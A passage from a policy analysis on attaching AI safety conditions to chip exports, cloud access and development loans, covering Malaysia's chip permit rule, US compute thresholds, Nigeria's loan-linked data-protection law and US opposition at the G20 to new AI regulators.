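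This is a legal duty on paper, but its legal basis is narrow. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the ministry relied on a power meant for weapons of mass destruction. Under that power, an exporter must give the government 30 days' notice if it knows or suspects that the chips will support such weapons. A company sending chips to a Chinese technology firm for ordinary AI work might therefore fall outside the rule, although the ministry's announcement said that all exports needed a permit. Baker McKenzie could not say how the ministry would treat such cases.

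The directive also depends heavily on American law. Its list of controlled chips comes largely from the American list, and permit applicants must include a re-export licence from the country the chips came from. For American chips, Malaysia would be checking that the American government had already approved the shipment.

Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysia required a permit to export chips but no licence to import them, and that data centres did not have to disclose their customers. Unless customs officers know which chips came in, they can check only the exporters who apply for a permit.

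This weakness became obvious in November 2026, when Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company already suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, drew renewed attention. On 10 November the Malaysian trade minister said the government was not investigating Megaspeed's local subsidiary because it had no credible evidence or formal request from abroad. Three days later, sixteen months after the permit rule began, the ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had since left the country and, if so, whether legally.

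Malaysia's government acted faster once the United States had published its rule. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the day before the rule took effect, the trade minister told operators to comply. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia ordered the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to host, rent to or do any other business with them. This order is probably the closest Malaysia has come to enforcing the American conditions, although nobody has yet shown how well operators are obeying it.

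The United States was asking its partners to catch chip smugglers without always giving them the information they needed. On 1 December, Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that the government could not enforce the rules without knowing who was bringing the chips in. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he wanted the United States to supply the names. Singapore had made a similar complaint, saying that American officials gave it limited information or assistance during a 2025 investigation into Megaspeed and other companies.

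According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, would let Washington require American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. But Malaysia would not impose similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere, or stop them from investing in the country. This does not match the November rule as Morrison Foerster describes it, which mainly concerns chips entering the five countries or changing hands there, so Anwar may have been describing a separate demand in the trade negotiations. Either way, both the condition he accepted and the one he refused were commercial or diplomatic.

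Malaysia had good reason to cooperate. Data centres made up 43.9 per cent of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 per cent in 2021. Before the rule appeared, bankers told The Straits Times that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled. One executive said "no lender will touch you" once the United States opens an investigation. Banks were avoiding Malaysian companies because of the risk of an American penalty, much as they avoid customers in countries on the money laundering grey list.

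But cooperation did not keep Malaysia off the American list. A government that changes its rules and still faces new restrictions will expect a lower q, the chance in the compliance formula that compliance brings access. American officials could reply that Malaysia had not really complied, since it had adopted a permit rule but done little to enforce it. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Washington had planned to combine restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand with the formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule. Washington did both in one rule sixteen months later. The permit may have helped delay the restrictions, but the administration was slow to finish many of its chip rules, so the delay could be unrelated to Malaysia.

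### Why diversion rules are easier to demand

With a diversion rule, the United States asks another government to help enforce an existing American list. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), for example, explains that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to buy advanced chips wherever it is located. An official can look up who owns the company. Malaysia could adapt the American product codes, so that its category 3U090 covers the same chips as 3A090 in the American regulations. Nobody has written a comparable list for safe AI models that a government could copy into its own law in ten days.

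Sellers can also impose many of the conditions by contract, without any action by the host country's parliament. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit their Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer. A chip seller could also require buyers to test their AI models, but it would have to judge the tests itself or find someone else who could, and it would risk losing the sale to a less demanding competitor.

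American officials also have more to lose when chips go missing than when a foreign government fails to inspect its AI developers. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the November rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, and Lutnick was under pressure to strengthen controls. A skipped inspection involves no missing shipment that a newspaper or a congressional committee could trace, so American officials are unlikely to be blamed for it unless it leads to a disaster.

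Export officials also have limited time. The Carnegie Endowment warned that relying on separate deals could mean dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the government had the staff to handle. Assessing another country's AI regulator would add technical work that officials have not been trained to do.

However, a condition may be expensive to accept even if it is easy to demand. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Cutting off those customers could cost the country far more than setting up a small office to supervise AI developers, of which Malaysia has few. Malaysia might therefore have accepted a modest safety rule more readily than some of the demands the United States did make. If so, the shortage of safety rules in these bargains reflects what the United States asked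 for more than what its partners would refuse.

### Leverage after delivery

A supplier has the most leverage before it ships the chips, because afterwards the buyer can usually keep using them even if it breaks its promises.

The effect of conditions on chip sales depends on the delivery schedule. Suppose a country expects chips worth 100 over five years and has no other supplier. Compliance costs 6 a year, or 30 in total, and a breach has a 50 per cent chance of ending all further deliveries. Before the first delivery, the expected loss from a breach is 0.5 × 100 = 50. This is more than the 30 that compliance costs, so the country has a reason to comply.

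Now suppose that all the chips arrive at the end of the first year. Four more years of compliance would cost 24, but the supplier has nothing left to withhold, so the expected penalty is zero. If the chips instead arrive in five equal yearly batches, 80 is still to come after the first. The expected penalty is then 40, which is still more than the remaining cost of 24. The same holds until the last batch:

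| Batches delivered | Chips still to come | Expected penalty for a breach | Remaining cost of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 24 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The example ignores that chips age. Leverage is weakest just after a large delivery and partly recovers as the chips get older. A single licence for a huge data centre is a poor way to secure a lasting promise unless it releases the chips in stages. The World Bank also paid out its reform loans in stages, but it rarely withheld money. A staged licence would work only if officials were willing to stop a shipment that an American company had already sold.

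The United States keeps some power over chips after they have been exported. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule also applies to later transfers, even when the current owner took no part in the original sale. But if a data centre was already serving many Chinese customers and fails to get a licence within 90 days, the penalty is "future export restrictions". Those are less of a threat to an operator that already has all the chips it needs for the next few years.

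Blacklisting can also threaten a company's use of equipment it already has, as it did when Malaysia told data centres to stop hosting Megaspeed and its affiliates. That measure relied on the Malaysian government's cooperation and targeted companies suspected of diversion. Blacklisting would be much harder to use against a government that had closed its AI safety office, because the United States would be asking that government to carry out the punishment.

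The timing of chip deliveries matters less for conditions that a buyer can meet once and for all. G42 removed its Huawei equipment as part of the deal that gave it access to Nvidia chips, and putting it back would have been costly. By contrast, an AI regulator needs money and staff every year, so a government could let it decline soon after the chips arrived. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) describes officials going back over old shipments to find out what had happened to them. A supplier that wanted a lasting AI regulator would have to keep checking in the same way, and still have chips to withhold if the regulator stopped working.

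## Could cloud services carry safety conditions?

A supplier that rents out its chips keeps much of the leverage that a seller gives up on delivery. If a company in Jakarta trains a model on machines in Virginia, the cloud provider that owns those machines can cut off the company's access within hours. Renting therefore suits safety conditions better than selling does. But the United States has so far used its control over rented computing power mainly to keep Chinese companies from using it, and a government that dislikes depending on foreign providers can build its own data centres.

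### Renting instead of selling

AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues for renting out access to chips instead of selling them. Unlike a chip seller, a cloud provider can keep checking its customers, watch for very large training runs and refuse whole countries. It also earns rent for years instead of a single payment.

Renting affects the compliance formula, p(V − A) > C, mostly by lowering A, the value of the outside option. In the earlier example, a country with its own data centres lost only 20 in the first year without access, because its existing chips kept working. If the country had instead rented computing power worth the same 100 a year, and could replace only 40 of it elsewhere, it would lose 60 from the first year. At a 20 per cent chance of punishment, the expected loss from neglecting an AI regulator would then be 12, more than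 the 10 that the regulator costs. The country that bought its chips reached that point only in the fifth year.

The chance of punishment, p, probably rises too, because while chips are scarce, a provider that drops one customer can rent the machines to another. Cutting off a whole country is harder. Its hospitals and banks may use the same provider for ordinary work, and few governments would cut off their service because a foreign parliament had failed to pass an AI law. A threat to refuse only new clusters above a certain size would be easier to believe because it would do less damage.

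The supplier's advantage is greatest when the data centres are in its own country, because a foreign host government could order a data centre to keep running even if the owner wanted to shut it down.

### A rule about customers

The American rule of November 2026 that introduced the country licences for chip sales also covers rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provided more than that amount to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

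Total processing performance is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) lists Nvidia's H200 at 15,800 units, so about 760 of those chips reach the threshold. The newer B300 is rated at roughly 60,000 units, so about 200 chips, or 25 eight-chip servers, are enough. An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading the work over several small sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

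This is a small installation by the standards of frontier AI. At 40 per cent of top speed in eight-bit arithmetic, 760 H200s would need more than five years to do 10^26 calculations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The installation is also slightly below the threshold of about 1,000 advanced chips at which Trager and colleagues proposed licensing data centres.

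Their licence would have applied whoever the customers were, whereas the American requirement depends on the customer's nationality. A Chinese-owned developer would count towards the threshold even if it tested its models thoroughly under EU law, while a Canadian developer would not count even if it tested nothing. The Canadian developer's provider would not have to show that any AI safety law applied.

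Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the rule makes one exception based on purpose, for recommendation systems used by online shops and social media. So officials were able to write a condition about what customers compute, but they used it to exempt ordinary commerce.

The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the possible penalties include import restrictions, new licence requirements and blacklisting. A government could reduce its risk of penalties by making its data centres check their customers. But Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for the five countries it treats as risky. A government that wants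 to leave that list therefore has to guess which changes would be enough.

Private companies are passing the pressure on to their customers, as banks do with the money laundering lists. Nvidia, for example, warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

Some of the computing power may move out of sight. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that a business called GPU Mart credited the rule with a surge in B300 sales, and that a vendor in Shenzhen also sold to Russians and Iranians. Both sell chips, so their claims deserve some caution. But an operator that loses its Chinese customers may well sell its machines, and no provider can end the service on a chip that somebody else owns. Buying the chips is at least expensive. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia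 cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that black-market prices for a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million even before the rule.

### Customer checks in American law

The new licence requirement applies to the chips, not to their rental. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export.

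The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would let officials extend existing export controls to remote access if the use could pose a serious risk to American national security or foreign policy. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

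The bill mainly gives officials a power. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that keeping Chinese customers out also requires know-your-customer checks by cloud providers.

An earlier proposal came closer to a safety rule. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement depended on what the model could do as well as who was training it. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the proposal.

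Customer checks are already a condition of some chip sales to China itself. Since January 2026 the United States has considered licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule's requirements include the buyer's procedures for keeping out unauthorised remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States, subject to government conflict-of-interest rules, must also test the chips. The test is meant to verify the chips' performance, according to the Federal Register. The government has therefore already designed independent testing as a condition of access, though the testing doesn't cover the safety of models trained on the chips.

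### What a safety condition could require

A cloud provider could write safety duties into its contracts, or the supplying government could demand that the host country put them into law. Contracts are quicker, but they would not by themselves create an AI safety rule in any country.

| Condition | Duty on the customer | Duty on the host country | What the provider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Show who owns the company and who will use the machines | Make every local data centre check its customers | Documents and payments, though a front company may pass |
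| Notice of very large training runs | Notify a regulator in advance and assess the risks | Give the regulator power to ask questions and delay a run | Chips and hours used, but not the quality of the assessment |
| Incident reporting | Report serious accidents and misuse | Set deadlines and investigate | Attacks on its own systems, and little else |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt dangerous training runs, and compares checks on cloud customers to tax collection. Employers withhold some tax before they pay wages, and inspectors audit the accounts afterwards. Similarly, a provider would check a customer's identity before renting out any machines, and an auditor would later review records of what the customer used.

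A cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips each customer has reserved and for how long, and roughly how heavily the machines are used, all without reading customers' data. Heavy, regular traffic between thousands of chips suggests one large training run rather than many small jobs. But the provider cannot tell from this what the model can do, what data went into it or whether anyone tested it. The provider learns even less when customers rent whole machines and install their own software.

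The provider can at least calculate the maximum size of a training run. Suppose a customer rents 4,000 H200s for 60 days. In eight-bit arithmetic, each chip can do at most 15,800 ÷ 8 = 1,975 trillion calculations a second, so the job cannot exceed 4.1 × 10^25 calculations. At 40 per cent of top speed, it would use about 1.6 × 10^25. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 as an example of the thresholds in regulatory proposals. With that threshold, this customer would have to give notice if it was training a model.

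But the customer could also train for 30 days with one provider, copy the half-finished model and complete it with another. Each provider would then see about 0.8 × 10^25 calculations, which is below the threshold. Detecting the full run would require combining their records, which competing companies are unlikely to do voluntarily. A regulator with the legal power to collect the records could do it, which is a good reason to put the duty on the host country as well as the customer.

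Thresholds also go out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. Under a cloud condition, a partner country's obligations would then change every year or two, which many parliaments would resist unless they had a seat on the panel.

### Access to closed models

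A company that keeps its model's weights to itself has even more control than a cloud provider. Customers send their requests to the company's servers, so the company can see what they ask for, limit certain uses and close an account at once. AI Frontiers notes that, without the weights, customers cannot retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

AI companies already offer some models only to organisations they have approved. A government could ask them to approve organisations only in countries that, for example, require incident reporting or have a regulator with technical staff. There seems to be no public case of a government offering access on such terms, or withdrawing it because another country lacked an AI safety law.

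The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting the "full AI technology stack", from chips to models and standards, to keep other countries from adopting a rival's technology. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the order promoting these exports, later warned that the United States might help build data centres abroad that ended up running Chinese models. He suggested that American developers run AI services in those countries themselves, with government support. "OpenAI for Countries" takes a similar approach. It offers local data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs, with commitments on democratic principles and safety. OpenAI makes these commitments as the supplier, so they do not require the partner government to regulate anyone.

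The US government might also lack the legal power to set such a condition. The Remote Access Security Act would extend existing export controls, but the November rule repealed the controls on model weights, so the bill would probably not cover ordinary use of a closed model even if it passed. The government would then have to persuade the companies to set the condition themselves, and they would lose customers by agreeing.

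The supplier's leverage depends on how much better the strongest closed model is than the next best choice, which may be an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. That leverage could be considerable for a short time. For example, a country's cyber-defence agency might badly want early access to a model that finds software flaws before attackers do. But an ally denied the model may leave weaknesses unfixed in networks that the supplier also depends on, so the supplier would have good reason not to carry out a threat to withhold it.

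### The push for domestic data centres

Partner governments have already seen a foreign company suddenly suspend services that a large company used every day because of rules made elsewhere, though the dispute was unrelated to AI safety. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. India had not joined the sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi and turned to an Indian company for email, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

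A country can respond by building its own data centres. If this raised the outside option, A, from 40 to 70 in the rental example, the gap V − A would fall from 60 to 30. The expected loss from neglecting the regulator would then fall from 12 to 6, which is less than the regulator costs. Domestic computing power may be more expensive than renting, but it protects the country against future demands unrelated to safety. Governments that have watched American chip policy change several times in two years may consider that protection worth paying for.

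Building data centres takes time, and most countries would still fill them with American chips. A cloud provider could no longer cut these countries off immediately, but a chip maker could refuse the next delivery. American suppliers would keep some leverage but could no longer see what customers were doing.

More domestic computing power is not necessarily bad for safety. A national regulator can inspect a data centre in its own country but may have no authority over one in Virginia. If the new data centres had to keep usage records and admit inspectors, the country would have better oversight than when it rented computing power from abroad. Without these requirements, neither the foreign provider nor the local government could see large training runs there.

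A supplier could give countries less reason to build their own data centers by limiting its power to cut off service. It could suspend service immediately only if a customer's training run posed an urgent danger, and give a country with a weak regulator several months' notice and a hearing before an independent panel. These limits would delay the penalty, but they would also raise q, the chance that a compliant government keeps its access.

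## Could development funding carry AI oversight conditions?

Many poorer countries buy few advanced chips and rent little computing power, so a threat to withhold either would hardly affect them. But they borrow for digital projects, and lenders have already made some of that money conditional on new laws. In Nigeria, lenders refused to pay for registrations in a national identity system until the country had a data-protection law, and Nigeria passed one. The new regulator has investigated hundreds of cases but gave up most of what it had demanded from Meta. For AI, lenders would probably achieve more by testing the systems they pay for and helping to fund a regulator than by only demanding a law.

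### Who pays for digital projects

Patchamuthu's *IDA in Focus* reports that the World Bank's fund for its poorest members has committed $4.98 billion to 42 digital projects in 38 countries. Another 206 projects have digital components. Little of this money goes to advanced AI. The Bank promotes "small AI", meaning cheap tools that run on everyday devices, such as an app that lets Kenyan farmers photograph a diseased leaf and get a diagnosis.

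The World Bank sometimes requires a law, as it did in Nigeria, or supports a new institution. In Ethiopia it helped set up an independent telecoms regulator while the country opened its market to competition. The Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) advises that voluntary AI standards need effective public oversight, but there seems to be no public example of a development loan that depends on an AI safety law.

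American export finance has more money available, though not specifically for AI. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* reports that the Export-Import Bank had $100.2 billion left to lend in September 2025. The International Development Finance Corporation may invest up to $205 billion over six years but has never committed more than $12 billion in a single year. Both agencies can support the American AI Exports Program, which sells packages of chips, models and applications abroad. The White House wants these deals to meet American security requirements, which are mainly rules against diversion. The institute, which supports the program, says the government's diplomatic help may include "dissuading burdensome foreign regulation". A country that accepts such a package could therefore come under pressure to regulate AI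 less.

The institute also estimates spending under China's Belt and Road Initiative at more than $1 trillion between 2013 and 2023, most of it on ordinary infrastructure. The EU's Global Gateway, launched in 2021, aimed to mobilise up to €300 billion by 2027 for projects ranging from railways to data cables. The United Nations has less to offer, though in 2024 its members asked the Secretary-General to propose options for a voluntary fund to build AI skills and capacity.

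### Nigeria's data-protection law

In February 2020 the World Bank approved a project to give more Nigerians a national identity number. It lent $115 million, the French Development Agency $100 million and the European Investment Bank $215 million. The World Bank's *Nigeria Digital Identification for Development Project* describes three conditions on the money:

- **A data-protection law.** Nigeria enacted it in June 2023, more than three years after the Bank approved the project, and set up a regulator, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. This also unlocked the French and European money.
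- **An acceptable identity system.** The lenders accepted it in March 2024, after security audits, simulated attacks and other improvements.
- **An amended law for the identity agency, to prevent discrimination.** The Bank expected this by February 2025. President Bola Tinubu signed a new identity act in June 2026, as Jimoh (2026), in *Tinubu signs NIMC Act 2026 into law, bolsters digital identity framework*, reported.

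The project could not pay for any registrations until Nigeria met the first two conditions. This was much stricter than the World Bank's reform loans of the 1980s, which the Bank usually paid out even when borrowers broke their promises. In the compliance formula, p(V − A) > C, the chance of losing the money (p) was close to 1.

Nigeria might have passed the law without the loan. Business Today's *African Countries Playing Catch-Up in Data Privacy Protection* cites a company report that 39 of 55 African countries had data-protection laws by 2025. Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026) attributes the trend since 2016 largely to governments copying the EU's data law. The loan may have affected the timing more than the outcome. It gave the government a reason to hurry, because some of the project's work could not begin until the law passed, as the project's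 coordinator explained in Biometric Update's *Data security rules needed for Nepalese digital ID, Nigeria's World Bank funding*.

The condition also contributed to a 22-month delay at the start of the project, which was partly spent waiting for the law. Slow recruitment and three changes of host agency added to the delay. Withholding the money did not stop the government from collecting fingerprints and photographs. The identity agency registered 74 million people before the lenders could pay for any of the registrations, and the project later paid for 22 million of them.

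Some of the most direct protection came when the project helped the agency cut the number of details it collected from each person from 86 to 10. The second condition also forced changes to the system the loan was paying for, and the lenders could check those changes themselves. A lender could do the same with AI by refusing to pay for a tool that reads chest X-rays until someone has tested it on local patients.

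### Did the new regulator act?

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (2026) reports 146 investigations in 2025, down from 213 in 2024, and has more than 38,000 organisations on its register. It describes its approach as "restorative rather than punitive". It has also begun to deal with AI. The law gives people a right to human review of automated decisions that significantly affect them, and the commission found that many companies ignore this right, especially in credit scoring.

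The commission faced a harder test in its dispute with Meta. After a 17-month investigation, it fined Meta $32.8 million in February 2025 and ordered the company to get users' explicit consent before using their data for targeted advertising. Meta went to court and threatened to close its services in Nigeria. The two sides settled that October. The newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies of the agreement for an investigation carried in allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026). Under the agreement, the commission set aside its orders, and Meta promised to use its "best endeavours" to improve and agreed to pay the commission's lawyers.

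According to TheNigeriaLawyer, the commission replied that it had reduced the fine, not cancelled it, and that Meta would make payments to the government, but it did not say how much. Even if Meta pays, vague promises have replaced most of the specific orders.

The loan conditions required a law and led to a working regulator, but they could not make that regulator stand up to a company with far more money and lawyers. The lenders had accepted the first condition as met long before the settlement. They could have withheld part of the money until the commission had enforced the law for a few years, but that would have hurt the identity project because of a regulator's decision about social media.

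### Rules for a country that uses AI

Most countries that receive development funding train no frontier models, and World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) quotes the Bank's chief economist as saying that they do not need to. Licensing frontier developers would therefore achieve little there, and four other kinds of rule would matter more:

| Area | A useful duty | What a lender could check |
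|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | Test a system on local data before buying it, and keep the right to inspect and stop it | Contracts and test results |
| Public-sector use | Tell people when AI affects a decision about them, and let a person review it | A sample of decisions |
| Incident reporting | Make hospitals, schools and ministries report serious failures | Whether reports lead to investigations |
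| Data centres, if the country has any | Check customers and protect stored models | Records and security tests |

These rules mostly guard against local harm, such as patients going untreated because a clinic's AI tool missed their tuberculosis. The rules would do little about a dangerous model trained in California, but they could do more where the country hosts computers on which someone could train or store such a model.

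A lender has the most influence over procurement, because it pays for the purchases. In Nigeria, the World Bank already reviewed the choice of companies that would register people for identity numbers. It could review AI purchases in the same way, without waiting for parliament. But these reviews would cover only purchases made with the Bank's money, and a ministry could use another budget to buy an untested system.

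Some data regulators could take on part of AI oversight. IAPP's *DPAs and AI regulation in Africa* reports that Morocco imposed a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019 and that in 2023 Senegal's regulator rejected a company's plan to monitor employees with it. Both decisions relied on existing data-protection law. Testing a medical model or investigating its failures would require other skills.

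### What would a small regulator cost?

Kenya's data regulator gives some idea of what oversight costs. It once asked for 50 million shillings and received 11 million, according to The Standard's *Data Commissioner laments Sh11m budget*. By the year to June 2025 it had 860.3 million shillings, or about $6.7 million. The accounts in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* show that it resolved 1,988 of 2,071 complaints that year but audited or inspected only 46 organisations. The regulator said it missed an audit target because private companies could not afford the accredited auditors.

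An AI office with fewer duties could be smaller. It might need eight people to review and test public purchases, five to investigate incidents, three to inspect data centres, four lawyers, and five managers and support staff. Wages for these 25 people would total $1 million a year if they averaged $40,000 each. Another $1 million could cover outside experts, equipment, travel and rent. The $2 million total is about 30 per cent of the Kenyan data regulator's budget. The staffing and wages are guesses, and good engineers might cost more.

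The office would cost $10 million over five years, or 2.3 per cent of the money for Nigeria's identity project. Lenders might get better results by helping to pay for the office than by only demanding it. Suppose a digital loan is worth $20 million more to a government than its next-best source of finance, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the lender will punish it for neglecting the office. The expected penalty is $4 million, which is less than the $10 million cost, so the government passes the law but underfunds the office. If the lender paid $8 million of the cost, the government would have to pay only $2 million, which is less than the expected penalty, so it would have a reason to comply. Without sharing the cost, the lender would have to make its loan worth more than $50 million over the alternative, or raise the chance of punishment above 50 per cent, to get the same result.

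Donors have paid for some of this kind of work in Kenya, but mostly for peripheral tasks. A World Bank project supported a quality-management system for the data regulator, according to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *ODPC E-Bulletin Issue 23* (2026). Germany and the EU funded the regulator's report on how data flows could help the economy. Neither contribution pays for many inspections. The regulator estimates that its plan for 2025 to 2029 will cost 12.64 billion shillings, or almost three times its recent budget each year. Kenya News Agency (2025) quotes the regulator's head as saying that it must pursue "project-based funding".

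Money from a large project can arrive late or stop when the project ends. The World Bank project that helps Kenya's regulator is worth $390 million, but Citizen Digital's *Kenya to receive Ksh.50.3B World Bank funding to boost digital infrastructure* reported that only 6 per cent had been paid out. A regulator's wages should therefore come from a separate fund, with the government's share rising each year. Fees could help too. Nigeria's commission reports 4.99 billion naira (roughly $3 million) in compliance revenue for 2025, up from 94 million naira in 2022. But an AI office that mainly supervised ministries and hospitals would have fewer companies to charge.

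### Pilots with governed chips

Gomes proposes using development money for hardware as well. Development banks, governments or a dedicated fund would subsidise chips with built-in safeguards for health systems, farming advice and schools. Gomes chose public services because the benefits would be easy to see there and adopting the chips would carry little political risk. Smaller countries would share technical experts through groups modelled on the regional bodies that distribute internet addresses. Each country would also need people able to test models and audit the chips' records, because otherwise it would be using a system of checks it could not govern.

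The pilots could show whether the chips work reliably and whether local auditors can read their records. They would probably reveal little about dangerous AI, because the main safeguard is a log of large training runs and a crop-diagnosis service does not need such runs. Many of the small tools that the World Bank promotes run on phones and would not use the chips. A national computing centre that rents machines to universities and companies would be a more useful test site.

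Compliance checks could also disrupt the services themselves. If an internet outage made a chip miss one, the resulting restrictions could interrupt a hospital's work. Gomes proposes letting chips verify their licences offline and renew them periodically, but a pilot should test this before patients depend on it.

### Is it fair to ask poor countries?

Low-income countries account for less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent. Conditions on development loans would therefore regulate the countries that contribute least to the risk from advanced AI, on terms set by the lending countries, which contribute most.

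This objection is strong against making a poor country adopt rules for frontier developers before it can borrow for clinics or schools, but weaker against rules that protect the country's own people from a faulty medical tool. Even then, withholding the money can hurt the people the rules are meant to protect. In late 2024 almost half of Nigerians, mostly women, disabled people and other disadvantaged groups, still had no digital identity and could miss out on government assistance as a result.

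Lenders could reduce the unfairness by putting more of the burden on the companies that sell the AI. A loan agreement could require the supplier to pay for independent tests, report failures in any country where it sells the same system, and fix them at its own expense. The borrower would still need someone to read the reports, but the company that profits from the sale would pay most of the cost.

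## Do the supplying governments want this, and can buyers go elsewhere?

A loan or a chip licence can spread only the rules that the lender or seller attaches to it. The United States, which controls most of the supply of advanced AI chips, is currently asking other governments to regulate AI less. On 19 November 2026, days after the United States moved to tighten its chip controls, President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and that the United States would not allow it (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

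The EU wants AI safety rules but has less to withhold. China favours common standards but objects to enforcing them by denying countries technology. Chinese chips are probably still too scarce and too slow to replace American ones in a large data centre, but a country that only wants to use AI can already download good Chinese models.

### What Washington asked the G20 for

In September 2026 the United States hosted technology ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, in North Carolina. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported beforehand that American officials would press the other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. At the meeting, the United States warned against an "FDA for AI", according to *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (IANS, 2026). The FDA approves drugs before companies may sell them, so the United States was opposing mandatory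 approval of AI systems before release, one of the strongest AI safety rules a country could adopt.

All the members, including China, endorsed a non-binding set of principles. The published text, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), does not tell countries to avoid new regulatory bodies, although The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that it did. Canada had signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety, so the Americans may have had to give up the stronger wording. Under the principles, governments should apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", limit new regulation to risks that existing laws cannot adequately address, and consider what they lose by delaying a technology. A government could still set up a regulator for frontier models and claim to follow the principles, because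 a general-purpose model that could help someone build a weapon arguably poses such a risk.

Three weeks later, Trump took a harder line at the United Nations, rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). That seems to rule out American support for the certification body that Trager and colleagues proposed. Brazil's president had called for AI regulation earlier in the same debate. Two months later Brazil was among the five countries facing new American chip licences, so its interest in regulating AI evidently did not exempt it.

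The administration is less united at home. Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the White House had finished a framework for reviewing some frontier models before deployment but had not published it. Officials were also debating whether to create a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed the idea. Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Trump conceded "we can put guardrails" on AI but dismissed many of the warnings about it. He said this a day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei.

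If the United States started reviewing models before release, it could more easily ask partners to do the same. They could no longer object that Washington was demanding something it did not do itself, and export officials would have a procedure to copy. But nobody outside the US government has seen the framework for these reviews, so partners cannot adopt it.

Congress is also acting, though mostly against chip diversion. Business Standard reports that an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia has encouraged China hawks to renew their push for stricter export controls. Stricter controls would give the United States more leverage, but their supporters want to use it to keep chips from China.

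### The agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia

The United States signed trade agreements with both countries in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Each accepted a long list of obligations in return for a revised American tariff. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, said one of its main reasons for signing was to protect exports and jobs by securing access to the American market.

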